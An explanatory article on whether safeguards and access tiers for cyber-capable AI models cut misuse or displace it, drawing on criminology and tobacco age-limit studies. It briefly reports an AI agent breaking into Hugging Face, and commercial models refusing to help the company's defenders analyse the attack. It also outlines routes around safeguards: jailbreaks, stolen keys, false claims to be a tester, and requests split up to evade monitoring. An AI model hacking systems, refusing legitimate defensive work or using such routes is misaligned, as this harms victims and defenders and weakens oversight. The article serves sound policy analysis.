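# Do access restrictions on dangerous AI capabilities reduce misuse or displace it?

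## What access restrictions on AI are, and what displacement means

An access restriction on artificial intelligence is any measure that limits who can use a capability, or for what purpose, without removing the capability itself. Developers and governments apply these restrictions to capabilities that could do serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping to build a biological weapon. Defenders say the restrictions stop people who would otherwise have done damage. Critics say the restrictions drive those people to another model or supplier and inconvenience honest users.

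The dispute became public in June 2026. Anthropic had just released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and was for a small number of trusted organisations working on cyber defence. On 12 June, after learning of a way round Fable 5's safeguards, the US government used export controls to bar Anthropic from distributing either version to any foreign national, Fortune (2026) reported. Alex Stamos, a cybersecurity expert at Stanford University, reviewed an analysis of the research and found no risks beyond those of other public models, including Chinese ones, according to *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers* (Winnipeg Free Press, 2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports a similar result, though the company had an interest in defending its product. It found that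 several less capable models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same software flaws. That finding covers only the flaws in one report. Anthropic also maintained that Mythos 5 could find and exploit flaws better than any other model, and an attacker had no obvious alternative source for that capability.

### One request through a closed model's defences

Fable and Mythos are closed models, which people can use only through an interface the developer controls, such as a website or an API (a channel through which programs send requests to a model on the developer's servers). Shevlane (2022) named this way of releasing AI "structured access". It lets people use a model without giving them the information needed to copy or alter it. By then, OpenAI was already offering GPT-3 this way, with an approval process and a list of forbidden uses.

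Suppose a man wants to break into a company's network and asks a closed model for an exploit, code that uses a flaw in the company's software to get in. He first needs an account and, for the strongest models, usually a way to pay. The account links his requests under one name, even if the name is false, and lets the developer limit how many he can send. Requiring an account deters people who are merely curious, but does little against someone with a stolen card or somebody else's API key, the password that a program sends with each request. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) lists stolen and leaked keys among the risks that come with APIs.

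The developer may also want to know who the user is, or where. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes a check that applies to only a few uses. The user presents a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card and may have to take a live selfie. Such a check can exclude minors and help to exclude people in countries the company does not serve. However, the company cannot learn from it what the user intends, and a user who passes may give the account to someone else.

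The request then reaches the model, which the developer has trained to refuse dangerous tasks. Trained refusal stops the man if he asks bluntly. But the model can't verify what he writes, so he can claim to be a security tester with the company's permission. Or he can look for a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to answer requests it would normally refuse.

Classifiers are smaller AI systems that run alongside the model, examine the request and the answer, and block the exchange if either looks harmful. On Fable 5, a blocked request went to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. In a later post on these classifiers, Anthropic put ransomware and other malware under prohibited use and exploit development under "high-risk dual use". Companies pay penetration testers to attack their systems, and writing exploits is part of that job. Testers differ from intruders in who they are and whose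 authority they have. Anthropic could not determine this from the text of a request, so it chose to block both until it had better ways to recognise testers. It also set the classifiers to block many requests that are probably innocent, a "safety margin" that causes false alarms for ordinary programmers.

If the man gets his exploit anyway, monitoring may still find him, though by then he has the code. The developer can search stored conversations for patterns that no single request reveals, such as a break-in split into a dozen harmless-looking requests. This requires records. Anthropic keeps 30 days of data from users of its Mythos models by default, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) warns of limits on its most permissive models when customers leave no data behind or use a third-party platform that hides who they are.

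An API operator can ban a user at any moment, but the ban only closes an account. The user can open another under a new name, borrow one, or switch to a different model. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks. So bans and jailbreak defences work mostly by making misuse take more effort, and their effect depends heavily on how many people will make that effort.

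### The kinds of restriction

Developers combine these steps into restrictions of different strengths. The mildest restriction is safeguards that apply to every user. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) records that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. In September 2026, OpenAI took the same approach with a far more capable model, GPT-6 Astra, which it released broadly with stronger protections. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) rates the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, and new ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

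Safeguards strict enough for the public get in the way of people who defend computer systems for a living. Developers have responded with trusted access, a tier that gives vetted users capabilities the public does not get. OpenAI reasons that better evidence about the user can justify a more permissive model, because the risk of a dual-use capability depends on the user as well as the model.

By late 2026 OpenAI's scheme was called Daybreak. According to its help pages, ordinary customers get standard safeguards. Individual adults and organisations can apply for Daybreak Blue, which reduces refusals on some models for work such as malware analysis and patch checking. Daybreak Red, for approved businesses, also reduces refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra and gives access to GPT-5.6 Cyber, a model that OpenAI trained to be better at finding unknown flaws and chaining exploits together. A newer model,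 GPT-6 Cyber, requires separate approval on top of Red. Approval has no effect until an administrator switches on access for particular users or projects, and OpenAI states that no contract or purchase guarantees a place.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers: Defense, Red Team and Specialized. Individuals can apply only for Defense, and the US government helps review new applicants for Specialized. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.2, which only vetted organisations can use, and Fable 5.2, which is on general sale, as the same underlying model with different safeguards. Google also reserves its most cyber-capable configurations for a separate tier, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, by the analyst firm Futurum Group.

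Many of the terms in these schemes concern customers who might pass their access on. OpenAI forbids resale and proxying. Anthropic weighs the risk of diversion when it assesses an applicant. A security firm that wants to use its Anthropic access on behalf of clients needs further approval. The clients may then receive a findings report or patched code, but they never prompt the model or see its raw output.

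A developer can also choose who gets access instead of taking open applications. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview, the forerunner of Mythos 5, to only about 40 organisations (Axios, *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*, 2026). In June, the US government took part in choosing recipients. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reported that OpenAI would offer its new GPT-5.6 Sol only to customers the Trump administration had approved. OpenAI complied but said it did not want such a process to become the long-term default.

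Other restrictions depend on where a customer comes from. Anthropic's terms of service exclude certain regions, including China. In *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), the company acknowledged that firms from those regions had kept using its models through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. It therefore extended the exclusion to any entity more than half owned by companies from an excluded region, wherever that entity operates.

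The June 2026 order restricted access by nationality. Anthropic could not reliably verify nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for every customer, as its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that evening. It restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations from 26 June and Fable 5 to the public on 1 July. Even a withdrawal of this kind counts as an access restriction, because the model still existed on Anthropic's servers and the company could restore it within a day of getting permission.

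### Open-weight models and the other substitutes

Developers can't enforce any of these controls on a model that people can download. An AI model is a file of numbers, called parameters or weights, that a computer uses to turn an input into an output. The developer of an open-weight model publishes this file, as Meta did with Llama 3.1 and the Chinese company DeepSeek did with DeepSeek v3. Anyone can then download, run and modify it. Users who run the model on their own machines don't have to log in or show a passport. No classifier runs unless they install one, and the developer can't read their conversations or end them. The downloaded model still has its trained refusals, but users can retrain it until it stops refusing.

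Shevlane surveyed techniques for preventing such changes, for example making a model so sensitive that any alteration of its weights ruins its performance, and judged that controlling software on other people's computers would be difficult. A developer cannot take back a published file, and its first recipients can pass it on. Withholding part of a release does not help much either. Microsoft researchers published a chatbot, DialoGPT, without the last piece of code it needed to produce text, because its output was often offensive. Shevlane pointed out that users could find substitutes for that code online.

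Cost is another kind of barrier, though a low one for small models. Solaiman and colleagues estimated in early 2025 that the largest Llama 3.1 model needed at least eight specialised chips, costing about $200,000 excluding servers. But users can rent such hardware by the hour, and the smallest versions of DeepSeek's reasoning model run on a personal computer.

Someone blocked by a closed model's restrictions may switch to an open-weight model. They may instead use a shared jailbreak, which someone else has found and posted, so they don't need the skill to find their own. Or they may go to an intermediary, a person or service that obtains access and passes it on, such as a reseller, a foreign subsidiary or a dealer in stolen accounts.

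People can get around restrictions on AI in roughly the ways teenagers get around age limits on cigarettes. An open-weight model resembles a shop in the next town, where the age limit is lower and the seller has no reason to ask the buyer's age. A shared jailbreak resembles a tip passed around a school about which shopkeeper never checks. An intermediary resembles an older friend who buys a packet and hands it over, which is part of what researchers on youth smoking call social supply. Shevlane earlier compared rules on whom AI developers may serve to the ban on selling alcohol to minors. The analogy with cigarettes is loose because a cigarette from a friend is the same as one from a shop, whereas the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by some months, an interval known as the capability lag.

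### The forms of displacement

Displacement occurs when a restriction blocks misuse in one place and the misuse then happens by another route. The term comes from criminology, where the standard worry is that burglars who meet better locks on one street will move to the next. Criminologists distinguish six forms, according to what the offender changes or whether someone else commits the offence instead. The AI examples below are illustrations.

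| Form | What changes | Example with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Where the offence happens | A user whom a closed model refuses puts the same request to an open-weight model |
| Time | When it happens | An attacker waits some months for an open-weight model with the ability he needs |
| Target | The victim | An attacker without help against a well-defended bank picks a small firm whose flaws a weaker model can find |
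| Method | How the offender goes about it | A user stays with the same model and tries a shared jailbreak |
| Type of offence | The crime itself | A would-be author of malware turns to writing scam messages |
| Offender | Who commits it | A developer bans a reseller of stolen accounts, and a rival takes over the customers |

Attackers can combine these forms of displacement, for example by waiting for a better open-weight model and then settling for an easier victim. They can also avoid a safeguard by switching to a type of offence it doesn't cover. Fable 5's cyber classifiers, as Anthropic notes, don't cover scams that involve no malware, though a separate classifier may catch them.

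A developer can observe some of these changes much better than others. A user who switches to a jailbreak is still on the developer's servers, where monitoring may detect him. If he switches to a downloaded model instead, he disappears from the logs, just as he would if he had given up. Offender displacement, in which one person stops and another takes the opportunity, is even harder to detect because no individual switches.

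A restriction on a closed model displaces only those who would otherwise have used that model. Criminals who use open-weight models after the restriction may not have been displaced by it, since they may have used those models before or preferred them all along for their price or privacy.

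## How displacement is measured

Suppose a restriction on a closed model blocks a share b of the misuse that would otherwise have happened there. Some of the people it blocks give up, and others find a substitute. The fraction who find one is the switching share, s. Because the substitute may serve them worse or better than the original model, the calculation also needs the relative harm, r, which is the expected harm they do through the substitute divided by the harm they would have done through the original model.

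If every act of misuse does the same harm, two things remain after the restriction: the misuse it failed to block (1 − b), and the misuse it displaced, scaled by how harmful the substitute is (b × s × r). Subtracting both from 1 gives the result:

proportional fall in harm = b(1 − s·r)

Suppose a restriction blocks 80% of misuse, 60% of the blocked misusers switch to a substitute (s = 0.6), and the substitute does half the harm (r = 0.5). Then s·r is 0.3, and harm falls by 0.8 × 0.7, or 56%. If instead 90% switch to a substitute that does 95% as much harm (r = 0.95), the same restriction reduces harm by only about 12%. In both cases, the developer would see the same 80% drop in misuse in its own logs.

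When s·r exceeds 1, the restriction increases harm. The switching share cannot exceed 1, so this happens only when the substitute is more harmful than the original. A downloaded model could be more harmful if the closed model's developer would have noticed the misuser and banned him halfway through. With s at 0.9 and r at 1.2, the same restriction raises harm by about 6%. Criminologists call displacement malign when it leaves things worse than before, and benign when offenders move to something less serious.

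If a user meets a refusal and then gets his answer with a jailbreak, an analyst can count him either as never blocked or as blocked and switched to a route with an r of 1. The formula gives the same fall in harm either way, provided the analyst doesn't count him twice.

### Counting people and counting harm

So far, every misuser has had the same s and r, but real misusers differ a great deal. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people who misuse a model, 950 are casual and do 1 unit of harm each, and 50 are determined and do 50 units each, for a total of 3,450 units. A restriction blocks all of them, and the available substitutes are as good as the original (r = 1). Twenty per cent of the casual misusers and 95% of the determined ones switch to a substitute.

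About 238 of the 1,000 people are still misusing AI, so the number of people misusing it has fallen by about 76%. But those 238 together do 2,565 units of harm, so harm has fallen by only about 26%. The average switching share is 24% if each person counts equally and 74% if each is weighted by the harm they do. The formula gives the right answer only with the harm-weighted share.

The result depends almost entirely on the 50. If no casual misuser switched, harm would fall by only 31%. If the determined misusers had to settle for a substitute half as harmful, it would fall by 60%. These numbers are invented, and they don't show how real misusers divide between the two groups. But the figures a developer publishes on banned accounts or refused requests are counts of people or events, and they can't show how much harm it prevented.

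Police evaluators have the same difficulty when burglary falls and pickpocketing rises. *Amending the WDD test to incorporate harm weights* (Wheeler, 2020) suggests weighting changes in crime by harm in a statistical test for displacement, instead of counting all crimes equally.

### Why crime often fails to move

Criminologists have the largest body of evidence on displacement, most of it from studies of situational crime prevention. Situational measures, such as better locks, make a particular offence harder or riskier without trying to change the offender. Access restrictions on AI work in much the same way.

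Guerette and Bowers's *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of such projects. The evaluations contained 574 separate checks for displacement and its opposite, diffusion of benefits, which is a fall in crime beyond the places or people that a measure covers. It found displacement in 26% of the checks and diffusion in 27%. *The Evidence on Displacement*, a guide for police from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, breaks down 572 of the checks by what the offenders might have changed.

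| What might change | Checks | Displacement observed | Diffusion observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Type of offence | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |

Displacement and diffusion are about equally common overall because of the checks on place, which account for 100 of the 152 observations of diffusion. Across the other four rows, researchers found displacement in 28% of checks and diffusion in 17%. They looked for the forms in those rows much less often.

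The 26% is the share of checks with evidence of displacement, whether a tenth of the crime moved or nearly all of it, so it is not a switching share. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*, two reviewers recorded only whether the evidence was "consistent with" displacement, and readers should take the percentages as a general guide. Guerette and Bowers had suitable data on the size of the effect from just 13 studies. When crime moved to other places in those studies, the displacement tended to be smaller than the gains, so the projects still reduced crime overall. In the formula's terms, s·r was usually above 0 and below 1.

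Rational choice is the usual explanation for why a thwarted offender would stop. People weigh the effort and risk of a crime against what they get from it, and the next-best crime may not be worth committing. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing gives the example of a casual shoplifter, who is unlikely to travel to a distant supermarket just because the local one has improved its security. When police closed streets and patrolled heavily around a street prostitution market in London, researchers found little evidence that the women had moved elsewhere. Many had done the work because it was an easy way to make money, and they gave it up when it became harder.

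Habit also limits displacement, because offenders prefer places, targets and methods they know. Ratcliffe and Breen's *Crime Diffusion and Displacement* cites a 1993 review of 33 studies in which John Eck found displacement least likely towards unfamiliar ones, a pattern he called "familiarity decay". Even a committed burglar needs time to scout a new district or learn a new technique, and he may never make up for the burglaries he misses in the meantime.

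Some theories of criminality instead predict that s should be close to 1, because people who offend to satisfy a drive or a need for income will turn to another crime if one is blocked. The Center rejects this as a general account but thinks that career criminals and people paying for an addiction are more likely to switch.

On the rational-choice account, s depends on the substitute as much as on the person. A burglar would have to move to an unfamiliar street with unknown risks, while a chatbot user may be able to switch to another website that works the same way. Low displacement in burglary is therefore weak evidence of low displacement in AI. Stronger evidence would have to come from products whose buyers could easily go elsewhere, such as cigarettes.

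Clarke and Weisburd, in *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits*, complained that preoccupation with displacement had led researchers to overlook diffusion. In their account, some offenders avoid places where nothing has changed because they are unsure how far the new risk extends. Offenders also exaggerate how poor the rewards have become for the effort involved. Someone banned by one AI developer might likewise assume that every developer is watching and give up on all of them. The formula has no term for this, so it would understate what such a ban achieved. But the effect may be weaker for AI, because a user can find out what a model refuses by asking it, while a burglar can't safely test whether a street has extra patrols.

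### The weighted displacement quotient

Bowers and Johnson (2003), in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects*, devised a way to put displacement and diffusion on one scale. An evaluator counts crimes in three areas, before a project (time 0) and during or after it (time 1). Area A is the target, where the project runs. Area B is a buffer, where displaced crime would most likely go. Area C is a control that shows the general trend. The weighted displacement quotient is

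WDQ = (B₁/C₁ − B₀/C₀) ÷ (A₁/C₁ − A₀/C₀)

The quotient is the change in the buffer relative to the control area, divided by the same change for the target area. If burglaries fall from 200 to 150 in the target area, rise from 100 to 110 in the buffer, and stay at 1,000 in the control area, the quotient is 0.01 / −0.05 = −0.2, which means the increase in the buffer offset a fifth of the reduction in the target area.

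A positive quotient means diffusion, and above 1 the buffer has benefited more than the target. Zero means neither diffusion nor displacement. Between 0 and −1, displacement has cancelled part of the benefit. At −1 it has cancelled all of it, and below −1 the project has done more harm than good. These interpretations hold only if crime in the target area fell relative to the control. If it rose, the denominator changes sign and the quotient is misleading, so Ratcliffe and Breen also report the numerator and denominator separately.

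The quotient takes the place of −s·r in the formula b(1 − s·r). In the example, the project cut burglary in the target area by 25%, and the net gain after displacement was 25% × (1 − 0.2), or 20%. The match is exact only if all the displaced burglary moved into the buffer. Cahill (2011), in *Using the Weighted Displacement Quotient To Explore Crime Displacement*, warns that Bowers and Johnson meant the quotient to show whether displacement had occurred, not to measure its absolute size. Cahill applied it to rebuilt public housing, using two buffers that reached 1,000 and 2,000 feet from each site. In Washington, D.C., the quotients consistently indicated diffusion. In Milwaukee they were inconsistent, and some indicated displacement.

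Critics of the reassuring findings object that most studies search for displaced crime only in a buffer, the streets around a project, so they miss an offender who crosses the city. Ratcliffe and Breen point out that a bigger buffer can take in places offenders would never have gone to, such as the far side of a river or another gang's territory, and crimes there have nothing to do with the project. *Measuring Immediate Spatial Displacement* attributes part of the problem to researchers designing their evaluations to detect a project's main effect, which leaves them poorly placed to detect displacement.

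Hodgkinson, Saville and Andresen (2020), in *The Diffusion of Detriment*, studied a city that had removed a "convergence setting", a place where offenders and victims tend to come together. Calls to the police from that place dropped at once, but trouble appeared in other parts of the city, and crime rose dramatically in some of them. One city can't outweigh 102 evaluations, but it shows that a local drop in crime can hide a rise further away. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing concedes that published figures may undercount displacement, because some offenders may move to another police force's area or take up offences that victims seldom report.

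The objection is stronger for AI because there are no neighbouring streets to use as the buffer. An evaluator would have to decide in advance which open-weight models, resellers and jailbreak forums to include in it. The control would have to be a kind of misuse that follows the same trend but that the restriction could not affect. Without such a control, the comparison fails because open-weight models keep improving, so misuse of them would probably grow even if nobody switched to them.

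### Marginal risk: the same question about open models

AI researchers have mostly approached displacement by asking what happens when a developer releases a model, rather than when it restricts access to one. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defines marginal risk as the extent to which open models increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond what closed models or older technologies, such as web search, already allow. For example, an open model may give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but it adds little risk if the same information is on Wikipedia.

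This applies the counterfactual behind b(1 − s·r) to a release. If the developer had withheld the model, a share s of the people who misuse it would have used something else and done r times as much harm. The release is therefore responsible for only a fraction 1 − s·r of the harm people do with it. People who argue that restricting a model is futile or that releasing it is harmless are both claiming that s·r is close to 1.

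Kapoor and colleagues ask analysts to describe the threat and the attackers, the existing risk, and the existing defences. Analysts should then give evidence of the additional risk, consider how easily new defences could meet it, and state their assumptions. The team applied these six steps to seven published studies of misuse and found six of the studies incomplete. The incomplete studies may still be correct, but on their own they could not establish that open models had increased the risk.

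The team judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for software that automatically searches for security flaws, because attackers already had good tools, including free ones. It judged the marginal risk considerable for faked sexual images of real people. Photoshop had long made such images possible, but open models let people without Photoshop skills produce them, and anyone could remove the models' safeguards. For an unskilled person, Photoshop was a substitute with a low r. The judgement about security flaws dates from February 2024, more than two years before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and should not be applied to today's models.

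The choice of baseline can determine the result. An analyst may compare an open release with the world as it is, or with a restricted release of the same model. Kapoor and colleagues insist that the second comparison must include the weaknesses of the restricted version, since people get around API safeguards too. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, observes that comparisons need a shared baseline, which analysts often struggle to establish. Comparing each model only with the one released just before it can also mislead, because each increase may look small even when the total is large.

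### The missing data

To estimate b, a developer needs to know how much misuse people attempted and how much got through. Its logs record the requests it blocked, but many requests blocked by strict classifiers are innocent, and the developer can't count misuse it failed to recognise. Testers can help by attacking the safeguards and reporting how often they succeed, though criminals with other skills and more time may succeed at a different rate.

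The switching share, s, is harder to measure because people who switch have left the restricted service. Smoking researchers can ask teenagers where they got their last cigarette, but nobody has an equivalent survey of people whom an AI model refused to help with a cyberattack. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) argues that restrictions push demand into places with less oversight, and offers evidence from related problems. US prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips. In a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders by the research firm Gartner, 69% of organisations had evidence or suspicions that employees were using prohibited AI tools. Both examples show that some people get round restrictions, but neither gives a value for s, because nobody counted the buyers who went without chips or the employees who obeyed the rule.

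The value of s also depends on when it is measured. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models the time each group takes to obtain an adequate substitute, whether by theft, through an intermediary, from a rival's release or in some other way. In the simplest version, the chance that a member of the group has one after t years is 1 − e^(−λt), where λ is the group's rate of acquisition. At Commey's illustrative rate for sophisticated attackers, 0.95 a year, 61% of them would have a substitute after one year and 85% after two. The same restriction would therefore look less effective if measured after two years than after one.

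Commey stresses that these rates are assumptions. The release date of a comparable open-weight model is not enough to estimate them, because people may be unable to use a model they can download. For example, the Chinese developer Moonshot published the weights of its Kimi K3 in July 2026, eleven days after announcing the model, but recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run it.

To estimate r, researchers can at least test the substitutes. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI's study before it released its gpt-oss models, compared them with models already available, including DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2. On a test of practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons, the larger gpt-oss model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model of the time, Zhang reports. A small gap suggests an r near 1 for that task, but test scores don't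 measure harm. An attacker also needs equipment, money and a way to avoid arrest, and these may matter more than the difference between two models. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) finds that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing alternatives, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes the counterfactual risk of open-weight models compared with closed ones as unclear.

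Some researchers use estimates where data are missing. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) estimates the risk of an attack without language models from historical rates, incident reports and expert judgement, then calculates how much the models add. This method is sensible for studying AI as a whole, but it would exaggerate the benefit of restricting one model, because a blocked attacker can still use all the others.

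The harm-weighted version of the formula needs s and r for each kind of misuser, and each kind's share of total harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes users only qualitatively, saying that many lack the skill or incentive to remove an open-weight model's safeguards, while highly motivated attackers remain a concern. Zhang found that risk assessments often leave the attacker's skills and resources unstated, so readers may not be able to tell whose r even a careful test measured. Commey's list of unmeasured quantities includes how long sophisticated attackers need to find a substitute, how many attackers only easy public access would enable, and how much harm those attackers would do.

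Several others on Commey's list concern defenders, whom the formula b(1 − s·r) leaves out. If a restriction stops people from protecting their systems, attacks they would otherwise have stopped will succeed, offsetting some of the harm the restriction prevents. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The company's security team asked commercial models to help analyse the attack, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the evidence contained real attack commands. The team then completed the analysis with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model it ran on its own machines.

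## Tobacco age limits and the shift to friends, relatives and proxy buyers

A teenager refused at one shop can get the same cigarettes from another shop, a friend or a stranger in the car park. This makes tobacco age limits a harder test of access restrictions than locks or street patrols. Researchers can also survey teenagers to measure both any fall in smoking and any shift to other sources.

Most of the research is American and concerns two policies. From the late 1980s, towns and then states tried to enforce the minimum age for buying tobacco, usually 18, which many shops had ignored. Any 18-year-old could still buy cigarettes legally and pass them on to younger friends. From 2005, some towns and states raised the age to 21, so 18-to-20-year-olds, who had been among the main suppliers to younger teenagers, could no longer buy cigarettes legally.

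### Enforcement in the shops

In 1992, the Synar Amendment required states to enforce a minimum age of 18 for tobacco sales as a condition of some federal health funding. Inspectors send an underage decoy into a shop to ask for cigarettes. The compliance rate is the share of shops that refuse.

In a controlled trial in Massachusetts in the 1990s, three communities enforced their tobacco sales laws for two years and three similar communities did not. At the start, 68% of the 487 vendors sold to minors. By the end, 82% of vendors in the enforcing communities obeyed the law, compared with 45% in the others. In three annual surveys covering about 22,000 high-school students in all, students under 18 reported only a small drop in their ability to buy tobacco and no decline in smoking. The two groups of communities did not differ on either measure.

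Interviews with young smokers help to explain this result. Researchers interviewed 68 smokers aged 12 to 19 in ten Massachusetts communities where at least 90% of shops had refused to sell to decoys. Those under 18 said that shops turned them away, on average, between "hardly ever" and "sometimes". The decoys were non-smokers whom the shop staff had never met, whereas real smokers knew which shops to try and often knew the clerk. In most of these communities, the main commercial source was a teenage clerk who sold to friends or helped them steal. If the shop had a camera, the clerk would pretend to check identification and the buyer would hold up a library card.

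A simple model shows how much a few remaining sellers matter. If each shop refuses minors with probability c, independently of the others, a minor who tries k shops will find at least one willing seller with probability

1 − cᵏ

At 82% compliance, a decoy who tries one shop succeeds 18% of the time, but an underage smoker who can try ten shops succeeds 86% of the time. The smoker's success rate is still 65% at 90% compliance, and it falls to 10% only when compliance reaches 99%. Real teenagers probably do better, because they tell each other which shops will sell to them.

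Not every smoker needs to buy tobacco. DiFranza's *Has Youth Access to Tobacco Changed over the Past Decade?* describes how older and more regular smokers buy their own tobacco, then supply their friends. In one survey it cites, 66% of young smokers had at some time asked an older person to buy for them (proxy purchase). The Massachusetts smokers had mostly begun with cigarettes stolen from their parents, then moved on to asking strangers outside shops. By 16 or 17, they all seemed to have friends who had turned 18 and would buy for them. Some had parents who bought cigarettes for them or for their friends. They seldom ran out, and when they did, it was usually because they lacked money or transport.

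National surveys recorded the same shift. Between 1995 and 1999, the share of young smokers who usually bought their cigarettes in a shop fell from 38.7% to 23.5%, while the share who usually gave someone else the money rose from 15.8% to 29.9%, nearly offsetting the fall. These figures cover only people who still smoked, so they leave out anyone who quit or never started because shops had become stricter. They show how the remaining smokers usually got their cigarettes, but they don't measure the switching share.

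### The dispute over compliance

By 2002, some prominent opponents of smoking had concluded that enforcement in shops was a waste of money. *Youth access interventions do not affect youth smoking*, a meta-analysis by Caroline Fichtenberg and Stanton Glantz of literature from 1985 to 2001, found no relationship between a community's compliance rate and how many of its teenagers smoked, whether it counted any smoking in the past month or only regular smoking. Fichtenberg and Glantz feared that the programmes could backfire by making young smokers feel like adults, as California Healthline reported in *Restricting Tobacco Sales Does Not Impact Youth Smoking, Study Finds*. They wanted the money to go to measures with proven effects. Also in 2002, Ling and colleagues called for health authorities to abandon youth access programmes altogether, arguing that teenagers would turn to social sources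 however well shops complied.

DiFranza, a doctor at the University of Massachusetts who had spent years studying such programmes, disagreed. His 2012 review appears in the Institute of Medicine's *Evidence on the Effects of Youth Access Restrictions* (2015), part of an expert committee's report on whether to raise the tobacco age. He argued that earlier reviewers had grouped programmes that disrupted sales with programmes that did not. Programmes that leave teenagers able to buy cigarettes provide no evidence of what would happen if they couldn't. DiFranza concluded that enforcement that disrupts sales will reduce smoking.

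Whether this answers the critics depends on how one measures disruption. Illegal sales to decoys fell a long way in the Massachusetts trial. If that is the measure, the trial counts against DiFranza's claim, because smoking did not fall. But teenagers' own accounts suggest that the trial barely disrupted sales, and so never tested the claim. Their accounts are more convincing because the decoys did not behave like smokers. Relying on them makes the claim harder to test, however, since most programmes record compliance rates instead.

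Some researchers have proposed that enforcement has no effect on smoking until compliance reaches a threshold. As compliance rises, a smoker's chance of finding a seller, 1 − cᵏ, falls slowly at first and steeply near full compliance, which is a reason to expect something like a threshold. The Institute of Medicine describes the evidence for one as mixed.

*The effects of community policies to reduce youth access to tobacco* (Forster, Murray and colleagues, 1998) reports a randomised trial in Minnesota that assigned seven communities to a 32-month campaign and seven to a control group. Organisers mobilised residents to press for new local laws, better practice in shops and stricter enforcement, and all seven campaign communities passed a comprehensive ordinance. Daily smoking among adolescents rose in both groups, but less in the campaign communities. Test buyers' success fell only slightly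 more there than in the control group, a difference that could have been due to chance. The campaign therefore slowed the rise in smoking without a clear effect on measured sales, which fits neither side's account neatly. It may have worked partly by changing attitudes, or the test purchases may again have missed what mattered to real smokers.

*The long-term effect of local policies to restrict retail sale of tobacco* (Chen and Forster, 2006) followed up on the same 14 communities. The gap in daily smoking was still there five years after the study began but had gone by the seventh year. Chen and Forster think it very likely closed because the control communities had adopted similar ordinances, which left little difference in policy to measure, rather than because of slow displacement, with teenagers gradually finding other suppliers.

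The best evidence for enforcement on a national scale comes from DiFranza, Savageau and Fletcher (2009), in *Enforcement of underage sales laws as a predictor of daily smoking*. They matched 16,244 tenth-graders from a 2003 survey, most of them 15 or 16, to their state's average compliance rate over the previous seven years. For each extra percentage point of compliance, the odds that a student smoked daily were 2% lower. Average compliance had risen by about 10 points since 1997, so they attributed a 20.8% reduction in the odds of daily smoking to enforcement, compared with 47% to higher prices.

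Enforcement was not randomly assigned across states, so other differences between strict and lax states could explain part of the result. The estimate did not change when the team controlled for cigarette prices, which tend to reflect how hostile a state is to smoking. Other researchers have put the effect much lower. *Comparing effects of tobacco use prevention modalities* cites an estimate that standard enforcement cuts youth smoking by about 2%, although the share of young smokers who reported buying cigarettes in shops fell from 40% in 1997 to 9% in 2010. If both figures are roughly right, young smokers replaced nearly all the lost shop purchases with cigarettes from other sources.

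DiFranza and colleagues found that enforcement had no significant effect on whether students had ever tried a cigarette. They had expected this, because only 1% of young people buy their first cigarette. Beginners beg cigarettes from friends, and the friends who buy them are mostly daily smokers. Enforcement therefore affects beginners only indirectly, when daily smokers find cigarettes harder to get and become less willing to share.

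### Why the switch was incomplete

The Institute of Medicine's committee accepted that when shops stop selling tobacco to minors, more minors get it from friends and relatives. But it judged the evidence it reviewed consistent with "incomplete substitution", meaning a switching share below 1. It reasoned that people smoke less when cigarettes take more time, trouble or money to get, so someone who must find a willing adult, wait for him and perhaps give him a few dollars or part of the packet will smoke less than someone who can walk into a shop.

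Finland set a minimum age of 16 for buying tobacco in 1977 and raised it to 18 in 1995. The first law produced a small, short-lived fall in smoking, and the second had no immediate effect. In 2000 the government required retailers to draw up and carry out plans to prevent underage sales, and smaller shares of 14- and 16-year-olds smoked afterwards. Over the same period fewer teenagers bought from shops and more got tobacco from relatives, friends or strangers, so displacement occurred alongside a real reduction in smoking. In 1999, Finnish 18-year-olds bought tobacco for friends more often than they had in the 1970s.

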